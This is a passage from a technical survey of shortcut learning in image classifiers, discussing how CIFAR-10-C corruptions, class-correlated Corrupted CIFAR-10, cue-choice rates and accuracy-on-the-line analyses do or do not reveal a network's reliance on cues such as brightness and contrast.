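Yin and colleagues measured which frequencies of an image affect a network's answers. They added a single wave pattern to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the error rate. They repeated this for every frequency, keeping the pattern's strength the same. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The networks trained with Gaussian noise or against adversarial attacks made far fewer errors on high-frequency patterns, but somewhat more on the lowest ones.

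Sensitivity to an added pattern doesn't prove that the network uses detail at that frequency to recognise objects. However, ImageNet networks trained and tested on images with only the highest frequencies left classified more than 50% correctly, even though people can hardly see anything in such images. Very fine detail therefore contains plenty of information about the class, and ordinary training doesn't discourage a network from using it.

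The table above gives more direct evidence. Gaussian blur lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 23.5 points, but lowered that of the low-pass network, which never receives fine detail, by only 3.1 points. Pixelation lowered their accuracies by 23.1 and 0.8 points, respectively. The blurred and pixelated images therefore still contained enough coarse information to classify about nine in ten correctly, but the ordinary network failed to use it. Part of its drop may come from mismatched statistics, since blurred images are much closer to the low-pass network's usual input. Recomputing the ordinary network's statistics on the blurred images would show how large that part is. The rest of the drop would be a good measure of its dependence on fine detail.

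CIFAR-10-C can expose this kind of shortcut because several of its corruptions remove or scramble the cue. For example, fine detail predicts the class in clean photographs but not in blurred ones, so the blur corruptions test whether a model relies on texture, much as removing the watermark from the pictures of cats and dogs tests whether it relies on the watermark. The brightness and contrast corruptions are different. Every image has some brightness, so brightening shifts the cue by the same amount for all classes instead of removing it.

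Contrast also provides the clearest example of a large drop in accuracy without any link between the corruption and the class. Yin and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images of all classes alike, so the noise can't have taught the network to associate low contrast with a particular class. Yet accuracy on low-contrast images fell from 82.3% to 57.0%, and the drop caused by lowering contrast grew from 14.0 points to 36.7. Someone who used that drop to measure reliance on contrast would conclude that the noise had more than doubled that reliance.

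Yin and colleagues explain this by frequency. They describe contrast and fog as low-frequency corruptions because the difference between the corrupted and original images consists mainly of low frequencies. Noise training makes a network depend less on high frequencies and more on low ones, which makes it vulnerable to corruptions that change the low frequencies. For contrast, the difference is (1 − c) · (mean − old value), a fainter negative of the original picture, so it is low-frequency only because photographs are mostly low-frequency.

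A simpler explanation may fit contrast better. Noise training used noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, so the network learned to disregard faint variation. If a picture's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.22, lowering the contrast to 15% reduces it to 0.03. The picture is then fainter than much of the noise the network learned to disregard. Yin and colleagues don't test this explanation.

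One of their results doesn't fit their explanation. Training a network on noise with the same frequency content as the fog corruption should have improved its accuracy on fog, but its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because most of the content of natural images is in the low frequencies. Networks also differ in which frequencies they are most sensitive to. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured this sensitivity from the gradient of the output with respect to the image, and found that it depends on the network's training data, training method and architecture.

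### When the processing goes with the class

Testing whether a network uses a corruption as evidence for a class requires varying the link between the corruption and the class. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) did this in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, and also ran a test like CIFAR-10-C on the same networks. They examined 47 visual encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other programs to use. Eleven were trained on class labels. Twelve were self-supervised, meaning they learned from unlabeled images by comparing altered copies of the same picture. The other 24 were vision-language models such as CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions.

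The researchers compressed images as JPEGs at six settings, sharpened them at three strengths, resized them by three factors, and resized them with four interpolation methods (ways of filling in the new pixels). Most of these changes are hard to see. None is a brightness or contrast corruption, though sharpening raises the contrast around edges.

They left the encoders unchanged and classified each test image by looking up the training images with the most similar embeddings. They used the ten nearest images on ImageNet and only the nearest on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of species. For each test image, they built five versions of the training set that differed only in how processing was paired with class.

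Suppose, as a simple model, that a training image's similarity to the test image increases by g if they have the same class and by m if they have the same processing. The last column shows how much more similar to the test image the images of the right class should then be than the others.

| Pairing | Training images of the right class | Training images of other classes | Lead of the right class (calculated) |
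|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | Same processing as the test image | Same processing | g |
| All different | Different processing | Different processing | g |
| Right class the same | Same processing | Different processing | g + m |
| Other classes the same | Different processing | Same processing | g − m |
| Random | Random processing | Random processing | g on average |

In CIFAR-10-C, the test images differ from the training images in the same way for every class. When all training images differ from the test image in their processing, m has no effect on the lead, however large m is. If the processing is correlated with the class, m either adds to the lead or reduces it. When it reduces the lead, the nearest images will tend to have the wrong class once m is larger than g.

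When all the training images were processed differently from the test image, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline, in which all images were processed the same way. Random processing had about the same small effect. But when processing was correlated with the class, accuracy rose or fell sharply for some encoders, depending on which classes shared the test image's processing. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly had no significant effect. Vision-language models were the most affected and self-supervised models the least. Some encoders trained on labels, mainly ConvNeXt models, were also strongly affected.

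An encoder can therefore look robust on a test like CIFAR-10-C and still give misleading results when image processing correlates with class. But Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that the effect sizes in this experiment come from extreme conditions. For each test image, they gave every training image from the wrong classes the same compression as that test image, which no real training set does. The encoders also hadn't learned any link between processing and class. Their embeddings contained traces of the processing, and the comparison with neighbours then used those traces to predict the class.

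Ramos and colleagues confirmed that the traces were there by training a linear classifier to recognise the processing from the embedding. On ImageNet, vision-language models could reach more than 80% accuracy for compression, sharpening and resizing, where guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. Interpolation was the hardest to recognise, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing.

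Cameras also leave traces in images. The researchers collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with the camera data stored in the files. People photograph different things with different cameras, so the researchers covered the central 95% of each picture to hide its content. All the vision-language models still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers.

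To test whether such traces can override the content, they used 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same object or scene, photographed once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner, which always came from the other type of camera, among a set of candidates. In one version, the other candidates also came from that other type, and in the second they came from the same type as the given photograph.

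Every encoder did worse when the wrong pictures shared the query's camera type. The largest differences were again among the vision-language models, where an encoder that had ranked the partner first nearly every time could drop below 85%. The partner photograph was the same in both versions, so the drop comes from the wrong pictures being more similar to the query, not from difficulty recognising an object in another camera's picture. This test is more realistic than the one with processed images, but it doesn't separate the effects of brightness and contrast from those of the many other differences between phones and older cameras, which may well differ in brightness and contrast too.

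Ramos and colleagues suspect that the self-supervised encoders are less affected because their training randomly makes large changes to the colours and sharpness of images. To check this, they trained a vision-language model with and without random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. These alterations made the processing much harder to recognise from the embedding and greatly reduced its influence on classification. They can't be the whole explanation, since SigLIP, a vision-language model trained without them, contains weaker traces of compression than other such models.

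### What a good or bad score permits one to infer

A low score for brightness or contrast means the network will probably do badly on images that are uniformly brighter or lower in contrast than its training images. This matters if the network will be used outdoors, but the score doesn't identify the cause. Recomputing the statistics can show whether the features survived the corruption, and comparing different networks can put an upper bound on how much information the corruption destroyed. Neither method can show that the network used brightness as evidence for a class.

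A small drop is somewhat stronger evidence against a strong brightness shortcut than a large drop is for one. If extra brightness pushed a network strongly towards "truck", the network should misclassify many brightened cats. Brightening lowered the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' ordinary network by only 1.3 points on average. In the example with cats and trucks, a loss of that size corresponds to a push of about 0.5 towards "truck", a quarter of the average evidence from the object. A push that small could still change the prediction for an ambiguous picture, but rarely for a clear one.

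Even this inference doesn't extend to shortcuts based on darkness or high contrast, which CIFAR-10-C doesn't test. It can also fail if the network recomputes its normalization statistics during the test, because this may cancel the change in brightness or contrast that would have revealed the shortcut.

A good CIFAR-10-C score also measures one trained network, not its training method. Ordinary CIFAR-10 training images have no added corruption, so a network trained on them had no opportunity to link a corruption to a class. A method that produces excellent CIFAR-10-C scores could still fail as badly as Nam and colleagues' networks did if it were used on a training set where most of the bright pictures are frogs.

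## How are the same corruptions turned into a test of reliance?

A researcher can test reliance with CIFAR-10-C's corruptions by linking them to the classes in training and keeping the test images much as they are. Nam and colleagues did this in class-correlated Corrupted CIFAR-10, the dataset from their swap experiment. Papers usually call it just "Corrupted CIFAR-10", so it is easy to confuse with CIFAR-10-C.

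### Building the training and test sets

The construction has five steps:

1. Choose ten corruptions and pair each class with one of them.
2. Choose the alignment ratio p, the share of training images that will have their own class's corruption.
3. Corrupt the training images. Each image gets its class's corruption with probability p, and each of the other nine with probability (1 − p)/9.
4. Train a network to predict the class, without telling it which corruption an image has.
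5. Corrupt the test images so that every class appears equally often with every corruption. Ten classes and ten corruptions make 100 combinations, so the 10,000 test images provide 100 of each.

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the alignment ratio is 99% and brightness is the corruption assigned to cats, 4,950 cat images are brightened. The remaining 50 are split among the other corruptions, with five or six images for each. At 99.5%, only 25 cat images have a corruption other than brightness.

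Nam and colleagues made two versions. The first uses snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, spatter, elastic transformation, JPEG compression, pixelation and saturation. The second uses four types of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle), five types of blur (Gaussian, defocus, glass, motion and zoom), and no corruption as the tenth option. Together they cover all 19 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions, but only the first includes brightness and contrast. In the second, one class consists mostly of clean images, so a network can use the absence of corruption as a cue for that class.

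*BiaSwap* (Kim, Lee and Choo, 2021) lists which class goes with each corruption in the first set. In the order listed above, the corruptions go with airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, so brightness goes with cats and contrast with deer. *BiaSwap* uses severity 4, as Nam and colleagues do in their main experiments. If the levels match those of CIFAR-10-C, the brightness corruption adds 0.20 to a pixel's value and the contrast corruption leaves 30% of the original contrast.

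### What ordinary training scores

Conflict accuracy is accuracy on the bias-conflicting test images only. The table shows both scores for a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, after ordinary training.

| Alignment ratio | First set, unbiased accuracy | First set, conflict accuracy | Second set, unbiased accuracy | Second set, conflict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45.2% | 39.4% | 41.3% | 35.0% |
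| 98% | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| 99% | 22.7% | 14.2% | 20.7% | 12.1% |
| 99.5% | 17.9% | 10.5% | 17.4% | 10.0% |

The same kind of network reached 80.0% on the first set when corruption and class were not linked. Even at 95% alignment, with 2,500 conflicting images in the training set, it lost more than 34 points.

The paper has no table of accuracy on aligned images, but the other two scores determine it. Each class has its own corruption in one tenth of the unbiased test images and another corruption in the rest, so

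unbiased accuracy = 0.1 × aligned accuracy + 0.9 × conflict accuracy

At 99% alignment, the network classified 14.2% of conflicting images correctly, which contributes 0.9 × 14.2, or 12.8 points, to the total accuracy of 22.7%. The other 9.9 points come from aligned images, whose corruption matches their class, so the network must have classified about 99% of them correctly.

Sensitivity alone would not produce such a gap. Brightening changes a cat image and a dog image in the same way, so a network that is only sensitive to brightening should do about equally badly on both.

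The size of the gap also gives a rough idea of how often the network goes by the corruption. Suppose it classifies a share q of all images by the corruption and the rest by the object, and gets a share r of the latter right. Then

aligned accuracy = q + (1 − q) · r

conflict accuracy = (1 − q) · r

and the difference between them is q. This gives 58% at 95% alignment, 76% at 98% and 85% at 99%. A real network combines the two kinds of evidence within a single image, so these numbers are only a summary of its behaviour.

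The formula is also a useful check on published results. At 99.5% alignment, it gives an aligned accuracy of about 85% for the first set and 84% for the second. Both are suspiciously low. Kim and colleagues measured aligned accuracy directly with a different network and found 98.6% at this ratio, and between 98.8% and 99.1% at the other three. The two scores at 99.5% may come from different training runs or stages.

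Nam and colleagues' results for milder corruptions are even less consistent. At the mildest level, they report 35.4% accuracy on the unbiased test set and 44.2% on the conflicting images. If both figures came from the same network and the same test images, its accuracy on the aligned images would have to be minus 44%. Their finding that stronger corruptions make the shortcut worse is plausible, but these numbers support it only weakly.

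### Where the wrong answers go

A network that relies only on the corruption and one that guesses at random both score 10% on the unbiased test set. The cue-choice rate distinguishes them by measuring the share of bias-conflicting images that a network assigns to the class indicated by the corruption. If brightening is the cue for "cat", for example, this is the share of brightened dogs, trucks and other non-cats that the network labels "cat". The table gives the scores of three idealised networks.

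| Network | Aligned accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Unbiased accuracy | Cue-choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes only by the corruption | 100% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Guesses at random | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ignores the corruption, recognises 80% of objects | 80% | 80% | 80% | about 2% |

The last network misclassifies 20% of the conflicting images. If these errors fall evenly across the nine wrong classes, about 2% of the images end up by chance in the class associated with their corruption.

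At 99.5% alignment, conflict accuracy was 10.5%. A network that used only the corruption would score 0% on these images, so this one must still have used the objects in some of them, even though 10.5% is about what guessing would give.

Nam and colleagues don't report the cue-choice rate, so the cause of the errors is somewhat uncertain. At 99% alignment the training set contains only five or six brightened trucks, and a network might misclassify brightened trucks because it has hardly seen any. The near-perfect aligned accuracy makes reliance much more likely, but counting how often the network labels brightened trucks "cat" would settle the question.

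### Comparing results between papers

In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021), Lee, Kim and colleagues drew their ten corruptions at random from a list of twenty, presumably the two sets above combined. Like Kim and colleagues, they used ResNet-18, a larger network. The table shows the unbiased accuracy of ordinary training in all three papers.

| Alignment ratio | Nam and colleagues, first set, ResNet-20 | Kim and colleagues, first set, ResNet-18 | Lee and colleagues, random ten, ResNet-18 |
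|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45.2% | 35.7% | 39.4% |
| 98% | 30.2% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| 99% | 22.7% | 24.5% | 25.8% |
| 99.5% | 17.9% | 23.1% | 23.1% |

The choice of corruptions doesn't fully explain the differences. Nam and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used the same ten corruptions, but their results differ by nearly ten points at 95% alignment and by five points in the opposite direction at 99.5%. The two ResNet-18 columns are closer to each other even though their corruptions differ. These columns come from papers that share three authors and may share training code. A score from one paper is therefore not a safe baseline for a method in another, even when both describe the dataset in the same words.

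The alignment ratio reflects both how often conflicting images appear in training and how many different ones there are. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping conflicting images at 1% of every training batch (2 images out of 256) and drawing them either from the 500 in the 99% dataset or from the 2,500 in the 95% dataset. Accuracy was 24.0% with the smaller pool and 36.7% with the larger one. Ordinary training on the 95% dataset, where conflicting images appear about five times as often, scored only slightly higher, at 39.4%. The variety of conflicting images thus seems to matter more than their frequency. This fits the memorisation account, since a larger pool is harder to memorise.

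### When the corruption is always right

*Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey, 2020) raised the alignment ratio for the first set of corruptions to 100%. Every training image then has its class's corruption, so no training image contradicts the rule "brightened means cat".

They tested an ordinarily trained ResNet-20 in two ways. It scored 12.2% when the corruption was chosen independently of the class, and 21.5% when the corruption was held constant and so gave no information about the class. These correspond respectively to the cue-decoupled and cue-removed tests in Clark and colleagues' lightness experiment. The 21.5% score indicates that the network learned little about the objects, whereas the networks in the lightness experiment did well without the cue. Much of this difference comes from the training sets. Half of the lightness images could be classified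 only by the object, while here the corruption reveals the class of every training image.

The 12.2% may be a conflict accuracy rather than an unbiased accuracy. In the same paper, a network trained on digits with a different background colour for each class scored 0.00% on the independent test. A network that went by colour would have scored 10% if colour had really been independent of class, so the digit test set apparently contained only conflicting images. The same may be true of the CIFAR-10 test set.

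Du's small test paired each corruption with two classes, also without exceptions in training. The corruptions were at severity 3, so the brightening was milder than in the experiments above if the severity levels are defined the same way. The 50,000 test images were the full CIFAR-10 test set in its original form and under each of the four corruptions. A network that ignored the corruption would classify about 20% of the brightened images as "frog" or "horse", the two classes brightened in training, because those classes make up a fifth of the test set. Most of the corruptions pulled predictions towards the classes that had them in training, though less clearly in a multi-layer perceptron than in a ResNet-18. Du doesn't report the overall share of brightened images classified as "frog" or "horse", so there is no figure to compare with the 20%.

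### Measuring the cue-choice rate

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, did report cue-choice rates for CIFAR-10, with a texture as the cue. They laid one of ten textures over each image and varied the probability p that it was the texture assigned to the image's class. This probability is the alignment ratio under another name. They started from 10%, where the texture carries no information about the class.

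They express the strength of the link as mutual information, the number of bits that the texture reveals about the class. With K equally common classes, it is

I = log₂K + p · log₂p + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

The first term is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the texture, which is 3.32 bits for ten classes. The other two terms subtract the uncertainty that remains after seeing it, when the class is the one paired with the texture with probability p and each of the others with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). The result is 0 at p = 10% and 3.32 bits at p = 100%.

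In one experiment, they kept seven sets of image features fixed and trained only a simple classifier, called a probe, on each. The features were the raw pixels and the outputs of six pretrained networks. The table gives averages over all seven, with the bits and the unbiased accuracy calculated from the formulas above.

| Alignment ratio | Bits | Aligned accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Unbiased accuracy (calculated) | Cue-choice rate | Accuracy with the texture removed |
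|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 57.0% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 25% | 0.13 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 56.9% | 9.9% | 66.1% |
| 50% | 0.74 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 54.1% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 1.72 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 49.5% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 3.32 | 100.0% | 11.4% | 20.3% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

(Park and colleagues describe the test behind the third column as one that preserves the training correlation. It must have contained only aligned images, though. At a ratio of 75%, a test set with the same mixture as the training set would allow at most 75% + 0.25 × 44.9%, or 86.2%.)

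When the texture carries no information about the class, the model misclassifies 43.1% of conflicting images. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive 4.8% of the answers, close to the measured cue-choice rate of 4.9%. Raising the alignment ratio to 50% nearly quadruples the cue-choice rate but lowers unbiased accuracy by only 2.9 points and accuracy without the texture by 0.2. Unbiased accuracy falls so little because the texture helps on aligned images, and because some of the conflicting images it pushes into the wrong class would have been misclassified anyway. The cue-choice rate is therefore much better for detecting weak reliance.

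High accuracy on images like those in training is even less informative about whether a model relies on a shortcut. Park and colleagues compare two probes on the same vision transformer. One was trained on images of which half had the texture that matched their class, and the other on degraded images that all had the matching texture. Their aligned accuracies were nearly equal, at 89.4% and 89.1%, but conflict accuracy was 72.5% for the first probe and 3.7% for the second, and the cue-choice rate was 8.9% for the first and 85.1% for the second. Degrading the training images evidently doesn't prevent a shortcut if the cue survives.

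They also varied the strength of the texture overlay.

| Overlay strength | Conflict accuracy at 10% alignment | Conflict accuracy at 100% alignment | Cue-choice rate at 10% alignment | Cue-choice rate at 100% alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 70.4% | 28.2% | 3.3% | 60.3% |
| 0.25 | 62.2% | 15.8% | 4.3% | 78.6% |
| 0.35 | 56.9% | 11.4% | 4.9% | 85.5% |
| 0.50 | 52.0% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 90.3% |

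These results show both sensitivity and reliance. At 10% alignment, texture does not help the probes predict the class, but a stronger overlay still lowers their accuracy by 18.4 points because it hides more of the object. The cue-choice rate hardly changes, so this drop reflects sensitivity. Raising alignment from 10% to 100% does not change how the test images look, but it increases the cue-choice rate more than fifteenfold at every overlay strength, which shows reliance.

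Nam and colleagues' four alignment ratios correspond to 2.88, 3.12, 3.21 and 3.26 bits, all close to the maximum, so their experiments provide little evidence about the weaker links that Park and colleagues cover. The two sets of results don't form a single curve because the cues and the training differ.

### Training the whole network, and then fine-tuning it

A probe can only use information already in the features, so Park and colleagues also trained two whole networks, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18. They then continued training both on images whose texture strongly predicted the class. The table gives conflict accuracy, then cue-choice rate, averaged over both networks.

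| Alignment ratio in the first stage | Before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5%, 6.8% | 4.7%, 82.7% | 0.0%, 100.0% |
| 25% | 24.3%, 29.0% | 1.7%, 94.1% | 0.0%, 100.0% |
| 50% | 15.4%, 55.8% | 0.6%, 98.1% | 0.0%, 100.0% |
| 75% | 8.8%, 74.7% | 0.2%, 99.4% | 0.0%, 100.0% |
| 100% | 0.0%, 100.0% | 0.0%, 100.0% | 0.0%, 100.0% |

A network that had learned to do without the texture began using it as a shortcut within one pass through the new data. Park and colleagues conclude that breaking the link early in training does not protect the network permanently, and that the link has to stay broken during fine-tuning. A low cue-choice rate therefore applies only to the network as tested, and anyone who fine-tunes it on new images has to measure the rate again.

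These networks recognised objects poorly even when the texture was uninformative, getting only 30.5% of the conflicting images right. Nam and colleagues' ResNet-20 reached 80.0% on strongly corrupted images without a link. A network that recognises objects poorly has less accuracy to lose by switching to the texture, so the collapse might be slower in a well-trained one.

### What the results don't settle about brightness and contrast

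None of these papers gives a separate CIFAR-10 result for reliance on brightness or contrast. Nam and colleagues' scores are averages over ten corruptions, and results for individual corruptions can differ widely even when the average is low. If their network at 99% alignment did not rely on brightness at all and recognised 80% of the objects in brightened images, its average conflict accuracy would still be 14.2% if the other nine corruptions averaged 6.9%.

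The swap experiment does show that both cues were easy to detect. A network trained to name the corruption, when it had no link to the object, was right 99.6% of the time. Even if every mistake had been on a brightened image, the network would have recognised at least 96% of the brightened images, and the same holds for contrast. But a network can detect a cue without giving it priority over the object, as the watermarked cats showed.

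Several of the other corruptions also damage the object. Darlow and colleagues note that elastic distortion, JPEG compression and pixelation can't be undone, whereas brightness and contrast changes are easier to reverse. When the object is hard to make out, the corruption becomes a more useful cue for the network. Results dominated by destructive corruptions could therefore overstate how readily networks rely on milder ones.

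The pairing of corruptions with classes is also arbitrary. Ten corruptions and ten classes allow about 3.6 million pairings, and there is no particular reason to pair brightness with cats. The choice could still matter. Airplanes often appear against a bright sky, so a network might learn brightness more easily as a cue for "airplane" than for "cat". Repeating the experiment with several random pairings would show how much the scores depend on the pairing.

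Clark and colleagues isolated lightness, but with two broad classes of larger photographs. A comparable experiment on CIFAR-10 would be simple. Researchers would brighten most of the cats in the training set and a few images of every other class, leave the rest clean, and train a network on the result. They would then run it on the CIFAR-10-C brightness images of the same severity and count how many of the 9,000 non-cat images it labels "cat". A second network, trained with the same number of brightened images spread evenly over all classes, would show how many of these errors to expect without a shortcut. Replacing brightness with contrast in both training and testing would give the corresponding test for contrast.

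## Does higher accuracy under distribution shift mean less reliance?

Researchers who compare many models usually rank them by accuracy on each shifted test set. That accuracy depends on both how well a model recognises objects and how far it relies on a cue, so two models can have the same accuracy but rely on the cue to different degrees.

The table compares three hypothetical ten-class models on an unbiased test set. Model A ignores the cue and recognises 60% of the objects. Model B follows the cue on 15% of the images and is right on 68.8% of the rest. Model C follows the cue on 25% and is right on 84% of the rest. The values in the last column hold if the mistakes a model makes when not following the cue are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

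| Model | Aligned accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Unbiased accuracy | Cue-choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 4.4% |
| B | 73.5% | 58.5% | 60.0% | 17.9% |
| C | 88.0% | 63.0% | 65.5% | 26.3% |

A and B tie on accuracy, although B gives the cue's class four times as often on conflicting images. C has the highest accuracy and reliance. C is the best choice for somebody who only wants correct answers on images like these, and it beats A even on conflicting images. But ranking the models by accuracy gives the wrong answer about which one will most often call a bright dog a cat.

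A single accuracy figure isn't enough to work out both how often a model follows the cue and how well it recognises objects. Models A and B would also have the same accuracy on the brightness images in CIFAR-10-C if brightness were the cue for one class.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test images against its accuracy on shifted ones. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

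| Shifted test set | What changes | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | New images, collected in nearly the same way | 0.997 |
| CINIC-10 | Images of the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | Fog on every image | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10-C, brightness | Every image brighter | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | Noise on every image | 0.44 |

For CIFAR-10.2, fog and several other shifts, changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy, but not off it. Ordinary accuracy therefore predicts most of a model's score on brightened images, and a better score mainly indicates better general recognition. Contrast is not among the eight corruptions for which Miller and colleagues report very clean trends. R² can be high even when good models differ by a few points, because the comparison includes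 very weak models.

The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point that has that share of the area under a standard normal curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a shift multiplies these values by 0.7, a model with 84.1% accuracy falls to 75.8% and one with 97.7% falls to 91.9%.

Miller and colleagues derive such a line from a simple model of the data in which each of two classes forms a round cloud of points. A shift can move the clouds closer together and widen them, which sets the slope of the line. It can also move them in a random direction. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a given linear classifier uses, so this part of the shift barely affects the classifier.

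That last step fails if the direction isn't random. Reversing the link between brightness and class moves the clouds along the direction that a brightness-reliant model uses. Models that put more weight on brightness then fall further below the line.

### Effective robustness

If ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy, a training method deserves credit for robustness only when its models do better than the prediction. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this surplus effective robustness:

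ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β is the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same acc₁ typically reach. In their example, one model drops from 80% to 75% and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but the first loses only 5 points while the second loses 14. If standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically fell to 65%, the first model's effective robustness would be 75 − 65 = 10 points.

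A method can also raise a model's effective robustness by lowering its accuracy on both the original and the shifted test. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted test with the method minus accuracy on that test without it. On a test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

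Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and asked whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. They measured natural robustness on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by ImageNet's original procedure. Among models with a robustness method or extra training data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to brightness changes was one of the better individual predictors of robustness on newly collected datasets, but models trained with brightness changes had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

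ImageNet-R, a dataset of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, provides a counterexample. DeepAugment, a training method that artificially alters the training images, achieved an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R when combined with AugMix. Taori and colleagues confirmed this in their own analysis. Some artificial changes evidently help with some natural shifts, even if the average over many corruptions is a poor guide.

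Effective robustness controls for general skill, but it reveals reliance only if the link between cue and class differs between the two test sets. Suppose that 95% of images in the ordinary test set are aligned, as in training. Model A scores 60% on both the ordinary and unbiased sets, while B scores 72.8% on the ordinary set and 60% on the unbiased one, so the comparison reveals B's reliance on the cue. Clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C don't differ in this way, since neither links a corruption to a class. Also, if all the standard models used as the baseline rely on a cue, β already includes the usual loss from it, and an effective robustness of zero only means that a model is about as reliant as the others.

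### The misspecification argument

On popular benchmarks, the models with the best accuracy on familiar data usually also do best after a distribution shift. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, is hard to reconcile with the view that shortcuts matter, because a shortcut should raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it after a shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are at fault because most of them don't change the misleading correlations in a way that harms a model that uses them.

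A model with two features makes the argument concrete. Let the object feature average +1 for one class and −1 for the other, let the cue do the same, and give both independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier with weights w₁ for the object and w₂ for the cue then has the accuracy

Φ((w₁m₁ + w₂m₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²))

where Φ is the area under the normal curve and m₁ and m₂ are the features' averages for the first class in the test set.

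| Test set | m₁, m₂ | Object only | Object weighted twice as much as cue | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 1, 1 | 84.1% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Both features weaker | 0.7, 0.7 | 75.8% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Cue half as strong | 1, 0.5 | 84.1% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Cue uninformative | 1, 0 | 84.1% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Cue reversed | 1, −1 | 84.1% | 67.3% | 50.0% |

When both features weaken together, the classifiers keep their accuracy ranking, and the one that ignores the cue comes last. It also comes last when only the cue loses half its strength. Both are real distribution shifts in which relying on the cue improves accuracy. The ranking reverses only when the cue becomes uninformative or predicts the wrong class.

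Earlier work had made a similar complaint about particular datasets. FMoW-WILDS, a collection of satellite images, has different class frequencies in African and non-African regions. *Spawrious* (2023) objects that the FMoW-WILDS test images merely come from later years and don't reverse the correlations in the training data. FMoW-WILDS is also one of the datasets on which Miller and colleagues found a close linear fit, with an R² of 0.984.

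*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version of Colored MNIST that does reverse the link between colour and label. It has three groups of images. Colour correlates strongly with the label in the first group, somewhat less strongly in the second, and strongly in the opposite direction in the third. Standard methods kept high accuracy on the first two groups and did badly on the third, so average accuracy over the first two would not have revealed the problem.

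In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without any action by the researchers.

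However, the absence of a line does not by itself show that a benchmark measures reliance on a shortcut. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images weakens the line to an R² of 0.44, even though the noise is not linked to any class. Miller and colleagues think this is at least partly because the noise is structured differently from the images. When they gave the noise the same covariance as CIFAR-10, so that its pixel values varied together as they do in the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

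Models can fall on a line even when they all rely heavily on the shortcut. Suppose all the classifiers in a comparison give the object and the cue equal weight but differ in how much irrelevant noise they also pick up. If the cue becomes uninformative, each classifier's probit value halves, so the points form a perfect line. The pattern therefore depends on which models are in the plot as well as on the shift.

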